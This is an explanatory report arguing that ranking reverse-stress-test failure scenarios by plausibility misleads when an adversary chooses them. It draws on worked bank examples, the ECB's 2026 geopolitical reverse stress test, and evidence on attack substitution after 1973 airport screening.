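# Why ranking failure scenarios by plausibility breaks down when an adversary chooses them

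## What a reverse stress test looks for and what an attacker looks for

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and looks for scenarios that would cause it. Banks and their supervisors use it to find out what could ruin a bank, and the same method suits anyone planning for the failure of an airport or a power grid. The search usually turns up far more scenarios than anyone can prepare for, so the people running it tend to keep only those that seem most likely. That is reasonable for recessions and storms, but it goes wrong when someone is trying to cause the failure, because an attacker has no reason to prefer the likely scenarios.

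### Stress tests, forwards and backwards

A bank lends mostly other people's money and relies on its owners' money, called capital, to absorb losses. In an ordinary stress test, someone writes down a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and works out whether the bank's capital would survive it. For the calculation, the scenario is a list of numbers called shocks, which show how far each economic quantity that matters to the bank moves from its expected value.

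The choice of scenario therefore matters a great deal. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, asks for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible" in its current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026). Plausibility matters for a practical reason. As Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues point out in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), if an alarming result comes from a scenario that hardly anyone believes in, the bank's managers face an embarrassing decision about whether to react at all.

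Testers who pick scenarios by hand draw them from past crises or experts' judgement. Grundke and Pliszka (2015), in *A macroeconomic reverse stress test*, call the selection arbitrary even where each choice is reasonable. A test built this way omits any dangerous scenario that nobody thought of.

In a reverse stress test, the tester chooses an outcome, such as insolvency or a breach of the bank's capital requirement, and looks for scenarios that could produce it. The European Central Bank's 2026 reverse stress test does this for geopolitical shocks. Any scenario that produces the chosen failure is a breaking scenario, and there are infinitely many, since a slightly worse version of a breaking scenario normally breaks the bank too. Grundke and Pliszka therefore find the scenarios that use up the bank's capital, then calculate each one's probability and keep the most probable. For a simplified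 bank that borrows for short periods and lends for long ones, the most probable scenario combined an economic downturn with a widening gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. They judged this economically reasonable, but warned that limited data and heavy computation make such results fragile.

That second step, plausibility weighting, ranks or selects breaking scenarios by how likely they seem under a model, past data or expert judgement. The Basel Committee's definition of a reverse stress test does not include it and refers only to identifying "possible scenarios" that could lead to the outcome. Later writers have added it to the definition. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, define the exercise as finding the single most probable scenario that breaches a capital limit. They call this scenario the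 design point, a term from structural engineering for the most likely way a structure could fail.

### Measuring how unusual a scenario is

To find the most probable breaking scenario, a tester needs a number for plausibility. For a single shock, the tester can count how many standard deviations (typical-sized moves) it lies from the average. Several shocks at once are harder to measure because shocks tend to occur together. If two quantities usually rise and fall together, a large rise in both is less surprising than a large rise in one and a large fall in the other.

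The Mahalanobis distance takes care of both points. It measures how unusual a combination of shocks is, given their usual sizes and correlations. In symbols,

d(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

where s is the list of shocks, μ the list of their averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each shock varies and how closely each pair moves together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. A distance of zero is the average outcome, and the larger the distance, the less plausible the scenario.

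Take two shocks, x and y, each with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The formula then shrinks to

d² = (4/3)(x² − xy + y²)

The scenario (2, 2), in which both shocks rise, has a distance of about 2.3. The scenario (2, −2) has shocks of the same size, but they move in opposite directions, against the correlation, so its distance is 4.

If the shocks follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to several quantities), the most probable breaking scenario is the one with the smallest distance. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues, 2019) links a scenario, its plausibility and the loss it causes, in a method that derives any two from the third. Breuer and colleagues fix the plausibility and look for the worst loss, while a reverse stress test fixes the loss and looks for the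 most plausible scenario that causes it.

### The nearest way to fail

Suppose a bank's loss is 2x + y, where x is the size of a jump in interest rates and y is the size of a wave of withdrawals by depositors. Both have the standard deviations and correlation just given, and the bank fails when its loss reaches 7.

A scenario breaks the bank when 2x + y is 7 or more. The most likely of these scenarios must have a loss of exactly 7, because any scenario with a larger loss could be moved slightly towards the average, making it more plausible, and still break the bank. The candidates therefore lie on the line 2x + y = 7, which passes through (3.5, 0), where only interest rates move, and (0, 7), where only withdrawals do, and continues beyond both points.

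When the loss is a weighted sum of shocks, Traccucci and colleagues find the direction of the most likely breaking scenario by multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights. Here the weights are 2 and 1, so the first entry is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and the second is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The scenario (2.5, 2) causes a loss of 2 × 2.5 + 2 = 7, which is exactly the failure level, so it needs no scaling and is the most likely breaking scenario. Its squared distance is (4/3)(6.25 − 5 + 4) = 7, so its distance is √7, or about 2.6.

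Hurlin and colleagues also convert the distance into a probability. For two normally distributed shocks, the chance of a combination at least as unusual as (2.5, 2) is about 3%, but that includes harmless combinations. The chance that the bank fails is about 0.4%, or 1 in 245.

When no adversary is choosing the shocks, (2.5, 2) deserves the attention it gets. If the bank fails by accident, it will probably be through a combination of the two shocks close to this one.

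### The cheapest way to fail

Now suppose somebody wants the bank to fail. They also need a breaking scenario, but they have to bring it about, which takes money, time and skill and carries a risk of being caught. Together, these make up the attack cost. A standard way to describe the attacker's problem in computer security is an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that could lead to it at the bottom. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) give every step a cost and every disabled part of the system a damage value. One of the problems they solve is finding the lowest-cost attack that does more than a given amount of damage.

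In their small example, a cyberattack that halts production at a factory costs the attacker 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Forcing the door costs 2 units and planting a bomb costs 3, and together they destroy the production robot and do $310,000 of damage. If failure means a loss above $150,000, the cheapest attack is the cyberattack, but if the threshold is $300,000, the cheapest is the door and the bomb, for 5 units. In this version of the problem, every step succeeds once the attacker takes it, so there are no probabilities. They also solve the converse problem of finding the most damaging attack within a fixed budget, which is the form used in attacker-defender models of an oil reserve, a border and a power grid.

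The reverse stress test's search and the attacker's search differ in one term. L(s) is the loss in scenario s, F is the failure level, and c(s) is the attack cost.

- Reverse stress test: minimise d(s), subject to L(s) ≥ F.
- Attacker: minimise c(s), subject to L(s) ≥ F.

Suppose an attacker of the invented bank must spend 4 for each unit of interest-rate shock, because moving a large market takes a lot of money, and 1 for each unit of withdrawals, because spreading rumours is cheap. The attacker can leave either shock at zero but gains nothing by making it negative. The most likely breaking scenario would cost 4 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 12 to bring about, while withdrawals alone, the scenario (0, 7), would cost 7. Each unit of loss costs the attacker 2 through interest rates but only 1 through withdrawals, so the attacker uses only withdrawals.

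The distance of (0, 7) is √(49 × 4/3), or about 8.1. Under the model, the chance of a scenario at least this unusual is around 1 in 150 trillion. A risk manager who ranks scenarios by plausibility will discard this one, which is the right decision if failures happen only by accident.

Loosening the plausibility filter does not help much. Hurlin and colleagues recommend looking beyond the design point to other breaking scenarios that are nearly as likely, which is good practice when quite different scenarios could lead to the same failure. But "nearly as likely" would have to include scenarios almost five trillion times less likely than the design point to cover (0, 7). Re-estimating the model does not help either. Traccucci and colleagues suggest using correlations and volatilities from a crisis, when everything moves more. But doubling both standard deviations halves every distance and leaves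 the ranking unchanged, and no value of the correlation can bring (0, 7) closer than 7 while the standard deviation of withdrawals stays at 1. The model may describe ordinary withdrawals perfectly well, but it does not include what it would cost an attacker to spread a rumour.

The difference between the two answers affects what the bank should do. Breuer and colleagues propose finding the shocks that contribute most to the loss in the worst scenario and acting on those. In the scenario (2.5, 2), interest rates account for 5 of the 7 units of loss, so the bank would start there. If it halves its exposure to interest rates, the loss becomes x + y. The chance of accidental failure drops from 1 in 245 to about 1 in 38,000, but the cheapest attack still costs 7. If it halves its exposure to withdrawals instead, the loss becomes 2x + 0.5y. The chance of accidental failure then drops only to about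 1 in 890, but the cost of the cheapest attack rises to 14. A bank that can take only one of these measures has to decide whether it is more worried about accidental failure or an attack.

*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) models accidents and attacks in one diagram, but gives each accidental fault a probability and each attack step a cost, and assumes that a step always succeeds once the attacker has paid for it. Analysts who assign probabilities to both still combine them differently. If either of two independent faults can bring a system down, with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the system fails with probability 28%. An attacker who has to choose one of two routes with those chances of success takes the better one and succeeds 20% of the time. The survey *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) identifies this use of total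 probability for faults and maximum probability for attacks as the difference between fault trees and attack trees.

### When the two searches agree

The searches return the same scenario if, of any two breaking scenarios, the more unusual one also costs more to bring about. If the attacker's cost at the invented bank were three times the Mahalanobis distance, for example, the cheapest breaking scenario would be (2.5, 2), and the defender could use one list to prepare for both accidents and attacks. For only the top of the list to match, the most likely breaking scenario has to be the cheapest, whatever the order of the rest.

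The invented bank does not meet this condition, even though a bigger push in any given direction is both more expensive and less plausible. Cost and implausibility rank the directions differently. A huge wave of withdrawals with no movement in interest rates is very implausible, but it is cheap for the attacker. Small errors in the prices cannot explain this difference. The most likely breaking scenario, (2.5, 2), lies on the straight line between (3.5, 0) and (0, 7). When each shock has a fixed price per unit, the scenario's cost is a weighted average of the costs at the two ends, so it cannot be lower than both. The scenario is therefore never the attacker's only best choice at any fixed prices, and it ties for best only when x costs exactly twice as much as y. Prices that climb steeply as the push grows could change this by making a mixture of moderate pushes cheaper than one enormous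 push.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga remark that knowing what an attack costs helps a system's owner understand how likely it is. A defender who estimates likelihood from cost will also rank attacks in roughly the attacker's order, but only because this is in effect a ranking by cost. The ranking goes wrong when the defender instead takes likelihoods from a distribution fitted to years in which nobody was attacking.

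### Defences that an attacker can see

A defender might respond by finding the scenario that takes the attacker the fewest resources and guarding against it. At the invented bank, this means making withdrawals harder to provoke, perhaps by answering rumours within the hour. Suppose this works, and the resources needed to provoke one unit of withdrawals rise from 1 to 3.

| Breaking scenario (x, y) | Mahalanobis distance | Attack cost with y at 1 a unit | Attack cost with y at 3 a unit |
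|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2) | 2.6 | 12 | 16 |
| (3.5, 0) | 4.0 | 14 | 14 |
| (0, 7) | 8.1 | 7 | 21 |

The attacker's best choice is now (3.5, 0), interest rates alone. The defence was worth having, since the cheapest attack now costs 14 instead of 7. But anyone who had assigned a probability to each attack before the bank acted would have to discard those estimates. Although only the defence changed, an attack using withdrawals alone went from nearly certain to out of the question, and one using interest rates alone did the reverse.

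Strengthening a building reduces the damage an earthquake does to it but does not change the chance of the earthquake. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, centre their case against applying probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to terrorism on the contrast between such hazards and attackers. PRA breaks an accident into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Brown and Cox accept it for hazards that strike at random, but they object that an attacker may consult the defender's own ranking before deciding what to do.

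They give two examples. In the first, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they look too hard to pull off, and carries out the one in the middle. The ranking has therefore reduced the probability of the attacks it rated most likely to zero. In the second example, the attacker has little idea what will work and tries whatever the defender's assessment ranks as most likely to succeed. The assessment then comes true whatever it contains, so a list in random order would have been just as accurate. The experts could produce identical estimates in both cases, but the attacker uses them differently, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

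Both rules are invented, and few attackers can have read a government's risk assessment. But the argument doesn't depend on their having read one, because they can see guards and locks and infer fairly well what the defender was worried about when the money was spent. Keeping the ranking secret is only a partial answer anyway, as Brown and Cox go on to argue, because an attacker can investigate the options before choosing and may learn something about them that the defender never knew.

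## The European Central Bank's 2026 reverse stress test

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asked 110 of them to identify geopolitical events that could use up a large part of their capital. The banks identified wars, sanctions, trade disputes and cyberattacks, among other events. People cause these events deliberately, as an attacker would, but usually for reasons unrelated to the bank that loses money. The exercise therefore helps show how useful plausibility weighting is when a shock is deliberate but not aimed at the defender.

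### How the ECB set the task

The European Banking Authority runs a stress test every second year in which all banks face the same scenario. In the years between, the ECB tests its banks on a single subject, according to the consultancy KPMG's *2026 ECB geopolitical stress test results* (2026). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, told European lawmakers in July 2025 that the next test would look for geopolitical scenarios that could threaten each bank's solvency, as reported in Insurance Journal's *ECB Stress Test to Ask Banks Which Geopolitical Risks Would Hurt* (2025). By November the ECB was calling the likelihood of "extreme, low-probability events" unprecedentedly high. Because such events are unpredictable, it said, it would set the loss and have each bank work out what could cause it, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Banks Face ‘Unprecedentedly High’ Risk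 of Shocks, ECB Warns* (2025).

The ECB required each bank to find a scenario that would lower its Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio by at least 300 basis points, or three percentage points. The CET1 ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital, mainly common shares and retained profits, divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank with a ratio of 15% therefore needed a scenario that would reduce it to 12% or lower.

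For such a bank that would be a heavy loss but not a bankruptcy, since the international minimum is 4.5% plus additional buffers. The ECB left the scenarios open but based the size of the loss on past losses. Over the past 15 to 20 years, when an EU country's banks lost capital in a given year, the median fall was around 225 to 250 basis points, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). The ECB's target was slightly larger, and about a fifth of the banks chose a higher one.

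Banks used their own models and filled in an ECB questionnaire about their scenarios, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars' *The ECB will reverse stress-test banks on geopolitical risks in 2026*. They could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support they had not already approved. They also had to explain how the shock would reach them: through financial markets, the wider economy, or threats to safety and security such as armed conflict and hacking.

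The ECB published the results on 31 July 2026. The results do not change the additional capital that the ECB advises each bank to hold, but weaknesses in a bank's work can count against the bank in the annual supervisory review.

### What the banks chose

Each bank could name up to five triggers. The most common were military conflicts, supply chain disruptions, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. The most frequently named conflicts included further escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage tankers use to carry oil and gas out of the Persian Gulf.

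In most scenarios, the damage came either from borrowers who stopped repaying their loans or from a fall in the bank's net interest income, which is the interest it receives minus the interest it pays. The loan losses were concentrated in sectors that depend on trade, energy and supply chains, such as agriculture, construction, manufacturing and transport.

Every bank's scenario had to produce a loss of at least 300 basis points, but some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach it. The ECB compared the shocks with the historical record and concluded that a bank whose scenario lies "beyond what is statistically plausible" either carries little risk or has a model that responds too weakly to shocks. Ranking scenarios by plausibility alone would make the bank look safe in both cases, even if its model was poor.

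Banks reported much less strain on their cash than on their capital. Supervisors measure strain on cash with the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money it might have to pay out over a month of stress. The median ratio fell from 186% to 163%, still well above the required 100%, and several banks projected hardly any strain. The ECB objected that losses and withdrawals tend to occur together in a crisis. For the invented bank in the previous section, the attacker's easiest route was to cause failure through withdrawals alone. When the target is stated in capital, banks look first for losses on loans and work out the effect on cash afterwards.

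The planned responses had a similar weakness. If their scenario came true, 59% of the banks planned to suspend or cut dividends, and 40% planned to sell loans or other assets. Each plan looks reasonable for one bank, but in a crisis many banks would try to sell at once, and the ECB doubted that they would all get the prices they had assumed. These plans could fail even without an attacker, because other banks would be reacting to the same event.

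### Foresight and hindsight about the Strait of Hormuz

The strait closed while the exercise was under way. The ECB (2025) set out the task on 12 December 2025, and the US and Israeli military campaign against Iran began in late February 2026. By mid-March the campaign had "effectively closed" the strait, according to *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks* (2026), a paper from FIS, a supplier of banking software. The results came out at the end of July, five months into the war.

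About a quarter of the banks named the closure of the strait, but the published figures don't show how many of them foresaw it. That depends on when they chose their scenarios, and the ECB's final report gives no submission date. KPMG writes that banks had "in most cases" decided on their scenarios well before the fighting began, which makes hindsight unlikely as a general explanation. Hindsight could still account for all the banks that named the closure, because a quarter of 110 banks is only about 27. Even if two-thirds of all the banks had decided before the war, some 37 had not, which is more than enough to include those 27.

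The opposite criticism is that the exercise missed the crisis. Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. This is understandable, because President Trump's tariffs were upsetting world trade when Buch announced the exercise, and a bank looking for a believable geopolitical shock in late 2025 had a recent example. People who judge plausibility from memory tend to choose a variation on the last crisis.

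But choosing a tariff scenario was not necessarily a mistake. A bank that lends mainly to exporters may lose more from tariffs than from a war in the Gulf. KPMG also stresses that the ECB was mainly testing whether banks could analyse geopolitical risks, whichever scenario they picked.

KPMG's account also suggests that the choice of event mattered less than it might seem. Many banks modelled a sharp rise in energy prices that would bankrupt companies and put people out of work, leading to loan defaults. That analysis is useful whatever causes the price rise, so a bank could be fairly well prepared for the closure of Hormuz without having named it. But a bank still has to know which consequences to prepare for. The war also disrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, and few banks had enough data to work out which of their borrowers depended on them.

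### Cyberattacks and the capital target

The ECB also asked banks which non-financial risks might arise in their scenarios. Cyberattacks were the most common answer, with 86 banks naming them as relevant and 57 as the main non-financial risk. Disruption at outside service providers came next, with 44 mentions. The most common planned response was better protection and recovery of computer systems, which 74% of the banks listed.

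Yet losses of this kind did not count towards the 300 basis points. Forvis Mazars says banks had to assess non-financial risks in addition to meeting the capital target. A bank started from the required loss, looked for a war or recession bad enough to cause it, and then listed what else might go wrong, including an attack on its own systems. It did not have to work out what kind of cyberattack could cost it 300 basis points, or how difficult such an attack would be. Red-team tests of banks come closer to answering the second question.

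Some cyberattacks did enter the calculation indirectly. Of the 24 banks that left cyberattacks off their lists of operational risks, several instead assumed attacks on critical infrastructure outside the bank, and most of the resulting losses appeared as credit losses. So if hackers shut down a power grid and the bank's borrowers went bankrupt, the loss counted, but losses from hackers shutting down the bank itself did not.

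Banks put cyberattacks at the top of their lists of operational risks, but the ECB did not require anyone to search for a cyberattack that would seriously damage a bank's capital. This omission matters because a cyberattack is the exercise's clearest example of someone choosing a bank as a target.

### The likeliest scenario and the most relevant one

Hurlin and colleagues, like many others who have formalized reverse stress tests mathematically, look for the most likely failure scenario. The ECB instead told each bank in December 2025 to identify the "most relevant" events that could cause the loss. Its final report states more explicitly that banks had to design the scenario most relevant and material for them, "rather than the most pertinent and likeliest scenario".

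Plausibility still had a role in the test, which the ECB's press release (2026) described as finding "plausible geopolitical scenarios" severe enough to affect capital materially. *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, uses the standard supervisory phrase "severe but plausible". Under that standard, a scenario must be believable enough to take seriously, but beyond that minimum, being more likely does not make it a better choice.

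This leaves much more to judgement than minimising the Mahalanobis distance does, because the ECB's announcement and final report give no numerical measure of plausibility and no formula for relevance. Two banks with identical loan books could legitimately give different answers. That makes results hard to compare, but it also allows scenarios that a formula would exclude. A risk manager who has read about real bank runs might well consider a huge wave of withdrawals plausible and include it, even though the invented bank's statistical model treated it as almost impossible.

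Still, nothing in the instruction would lead the manager to look for it. The ECB asked banks about their exposures, but did not ask them to consider which of the scenarios that would break them somebody could easily bring about. Its standard is less likely than a strict ranking to exclude an attacker's choice, but a bank that includes it will do so through its own good judgement.

### The method of Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull

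Hurlin and colleagues published their method in January 2026, saying that the ECB's exercise had prompted it. They write a scenario as s = (g, x), where x is a list of economic shocks, such as changes in interest rates or commodity prices, and g is a single number for geopolitical risk. Zero represents the present situation, and a positive number means the situation has worsened. They suggest measuring g with an index by the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, which counts newspaper articles about wars, military tensions and terrorism.

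The first step is to work out how a scenario changes each borrower's probability of default (PD). The equation is

log( PD / (1 − PD) ) = log( PD₀ / (1 − PD₀) ) + βᵀx + δg

where PD₀ is the present probability, and β and δ show how strongly the borrower's sector reacts to economic and geopolitical shocks. Take a borrower with a 2% chance of default, and suppose that g rises by 2 while the economy stays as it is. If δ is 0.5, the odds of default grow by a factor of about 2.7 and the probability rises to about 5.3%. In a less exposed sector with a δ of 0.1, it rises only to about 2.4%.

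A simpler equation gives the share of each loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. The method uses these figures to calculate a severe loss for the whole loan book, allowing for borrowers' tendency to default together, and then calculates the bank's new CET1 ratio. A computer searches the scenarios in which the ratio falls below the threshold and g is positive, and returns the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.

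For each of several levels of g, Hurlin and colleagues then calculate the least unusual set of economic shocks that, together with g, would cause the breach. A risk committee could see, for example, that a mild geopolitical shock would be enough only alongside a very deep recession. They also reduce the large pool of near-optimal scenarios to a list of typically 5 to 12. They start with the most likely breaking scenario and repeatedly add the candidate that differs most from those already on the list. This helps the committee avoid reading near-duplicates, although every candidate must pass a test of closeness or near-equal likelihood before it enters the pool.

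The normal distribution may make extreme events look too rare. Hurlin and colleagues show that if a bank switches to the Student t distribution, whose heavier tails make extreme events more probable, the most likely breaking scenario does not change as long as the matrix of sizes and correlations stays the same. Only the probability attached to that scenario changes.

The paper contains no application to a real loan book yet, and anyone who attempts one should first correct the threshold. Hurlin and colleagues intend to reproduce the ECB's 300 basis points, but their formula is

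R* = R₀ × (1 − 0.03)

where R₀ is the starting CET1 ratio and R* the level that counts as failure. This takes away 3% of the ratio instead of 3 percentage points. For a bank that starts at 15%, the threshold comes out at 14.55%, a fall of 45 basis points. The ECB's target would put it at 12%. The two would agree only for a bank with a CET1 ratio of 100%. The ECB's own wording may have contributed to the confusion, since its December announcement spoke of a 300-basis point depletion "in its Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital" without mentioning the ratio. The final report refers to the ratio.

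The difference is large enough to spoil the result. At the invented bank, the chance of accidental failure was 1 in 245. If the failure level dropped to 15% of its original value (45/300), the chance would be about 1 in 3, and the search would return a fairly ordinary bad year. The fix is to set R* = R₀ − 0.03, and the rest of the method can stay as it is.

### When the shock is a government's decision

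Hurlin and colleagues treat geopolitical risk as exogenous, meaning that it does not respond to economic conditions in the model. That is a reasonable assumption for a euro area bank worried about the Strait of Hormuz. Governments in a war over the Gulf think about their enemies, their own trade and the danger of retaliation. They are very unlikely to have studied the loan book of a bank in Portugal or Finland. If that bank lends less to energy-intensive companies, it will lose less if the strait closes, but it won't change how likely the strait is to close.

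For the bank, then, the closure is like an earthquake in that its likelihood does not depend on where the bank ranks it. The problem Brown and Cox raised, in which an attacker reads the defender's ranking and acts on it, does not arise, so the bank could publish its list of scenarios in order of likelihood without making the list less accurate.

The likelihoods are hard to estimate. Earthquake rates change little over a human lifetime, so past frequencies are informative. But a government's decisions depend on its circumstances, and a step that would have been pointless in January may be attractive in March if a war has started in between. A model fitted to years when the strait stayed open contains little information about that change. It may also have the wrong correlations, because governments at war can combine measures that rarely occurred together in peacetime, such as blocking a shipping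 route while hacking an enemy's power grid.

Another problem is that g is a single number. A closure of the Strait of Hormuz and a blockade of Taiwan might produce the same amount of newspaper coverage, and hence the same g, but they would hurt different borrowers. Hurlin and colleagues allow for regional indices, which would help a bank whose lending is concentrated in one part of the world. But an analyst would still learn little from news coverage about what a particular government could do next and what it would gain by doing it. To learn that, the analyst has to examine the government's options and the drawbacks of each, much as a defender would examine an attacker's, except that the intended victim is another state.

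Market prices may be a poor guide to how likely these scenarios are, even though investors who stand to lose money have a reason to estimate the danger carefully. In March 2026, with the war under way, Buch said that market indicators of financial stress did not adequately reflect the uncertainty, as reported in Zawya's *ECB sees underpriced geopolitical risks, warns against easing bank rules*. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could show what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and that no such market exists. Without a long record or a market price, a bank that ranks these scenarios by likelihood relies mostly on judgement.

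The comparison with earthquakes also has limits. A single bank is too small to influence a war, but a government that wanted to put pressure on Europe might consider whether European banks as a group could withstand an energy shock. If it did, the banks' preparations could make the shock slightly less attractive, and the assumption that g comes from outside would not quite hold for the system as a whole.

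Ranking scenarios by plausibility fails completely when a government attacks the banks themselves. Hackers working for a state can examine several banks before they attack, and if any large bank will serve their purpose, they have good reason to pick the one that is easiest to break into. A bank that strengthens its systems therefore changes its own chance of being attacked, and perhaps other banks' chances too.

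## Airport screening in 1973 and whether attackers switch targets

A hacker who finds one bank well protected may try another bank, keep working on the first, or give up. The only attacker who has switched so far in this report is the one at the invented bank, who moved from withdrawals to interest rates because the example's arithmetic required it. If real attackers rarely switched, a defender could block the most likely attacks one by one and expect the danger to fall each time. Much of the evidence about real attackers comes from American airports, which began screening every passenger in January 1973.

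### Hijackings and what replaced them

Hijackers seized 277 aircraft from 1969 through 1972, about 69 a year, according to Evans's *Aircraft Hijacking*. In December 1972, the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines to inspect all carry-on bags starting 5 January 1973, and to check every passenger with a metal detector where they had one. In the first eight months of 1973, hijackers seized nine foreign aircraft and no American ones.

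These counts don't show what the would-be hijackers did instead. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied this by treating a terrorist group much like a business with limited staff and money. If one method takes more of either, the group should do more of what Enders calls "other similar types of attacks" in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. An early test, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990), found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that terrorists took more hostages in other ways.

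Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, then studied how the different types of attack affected one another. They used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, which gave them about 20 quarters before screening and 64 after it. Their method combines a vector autoregression, which predicts each type of attack from recent numbers of every type, with a variable that switches on when a policy begins. In its simplest form,

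y(t) = a + A·y(t − 1) + c·P(t) + e(t)

where y(t) lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter t, and a is a list of constants. The table A records how last quarter's attacks of each type affect this quarter's. P(t) is 0 before screening and 1 afterwards, c lists the immediate effect of screening on each type, and e(t) is whatever remains unexplained. The long-run effect can be larger than the immediate one. If screening cut hijackings by 3 a quarter at once, and half of any change carried over into the next quarter, the fall would grow to 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or 6 a quarter.

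Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, increased. The fall in attacks on diplomats shows that a defence can also reduce attacks it was not designed to stop. Enders and Sandler call methods that rise and fall together complements and methods that replace each other substitutes, and they found both in the data.

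Embassies are a second example. Stronger embassy buildings led to fewer barricade missions in the long run but more assassinations. According to the NSF, the US science agency that funded some of this research, Sandler concluded that terrorists were bypassing buildings and attacking people. The number of incidents can therefore fall while the number of deaths rises.

*Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, a US Justice Department summary published by CrimeSolutions, reports a pooled estimate from five studies that tighter screening led to about 6 fewer hijackings and about 7 more attacks of other kinds per period, usually a quarter. The effect on all attacks together was not statistically significant. The studies are not fully independent, because Enders, Sandler or Cauley worked on four of the five. The pooled figures also cannot establish the one-for-one shift from hijacking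 to hostage-taking that the University of Alabama describes, because they average separate estimates for overlapping categories. For example, one assassination can also count as an incident with a death.

### Other explanations for the figures

Hijackers had reasons other than metal detectors to stop in 1973. *The Government's Response to Hijacking* (Davis, 1973), written by a senior official at the Department of Transportation, reports that hijackers' success rate fell from 82% to 32% before the government ordered screening. Punishment had also become much harsher. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes) reports that courts gave convicted hijackers an average of almost 30 years in 1972–74, and that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976. Nobody had died attempting a hijacking until the third quarter of 1971, but after that 7 of 68 offenders did. In February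 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to return or prosecute hijackers.

The variable P(t) cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the detectors, since they all came at about the same time. This matters less for the question of substitution, because whatever made hijacking harder, terrorists who would have hijacked a plane still had to choose between another method and none.

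The rise in other attacks is harder to interpret, because it could have happened without any group switching targets. If terrorism was already growing in the early 1970s, and screening stopped hijackings but affected nothing else, hijackings would have fallen and kidnappings would have risen, as they did. Quarterly totals cannot rule this out because they do not track individual groups. The embassy result makes coincidence somewhat less likely, since attacks on less protected people also increased after a different defence was introduced at a different time.

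Many hijackers were not terrorists. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, estimated how the risk of a new attempt changed after each security measure. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced it significantly, but when they separated hijackers by motive, the policies had a significant effect only on those who were not terrorists. Someone who wants a flight to Cuba gains nothing by kidnapping a diplomat, so other attacks probably did not replace many of the prevented hijackings. The lack of a significant effect on terrorists is in tension with Enders and Sandler's finding that terrorists hijacked less, although a real effect is easier to miss in the smaller group of terrorist cases.

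The 1973 case therefore provides good evidence that hijackings fell, but only suggestive evidence that attackers switched to other kinds of attack. It shows that a defender who counts only the attacks a measure was meant to stop may overestimate its benefit.

### How often ordinary crime moves

Criminologists, who have far more cases to work with, call substitution "displacement". They call the opposite effect, in which places or targets outside a scheme also become safer, "diffusion of benefits". *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, for instance with better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations that could reveal either effect. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. In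 the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime usually moved than was prevented.

The 26% is the share of observations in which two reviewers saw evidence "consistent with" displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions about policing. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that, on average, crime fell in places where police had concentrated their efforts. The average change nearby was not statistically significant but leaned towards improvement. 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public programmes, gives this review a low confidence rating. Another review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered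 43 studies of larger areas, where offenders would have to travel further to escape the extra policing. Displacement was again uncommon, and less likely than diffusion of benefits.

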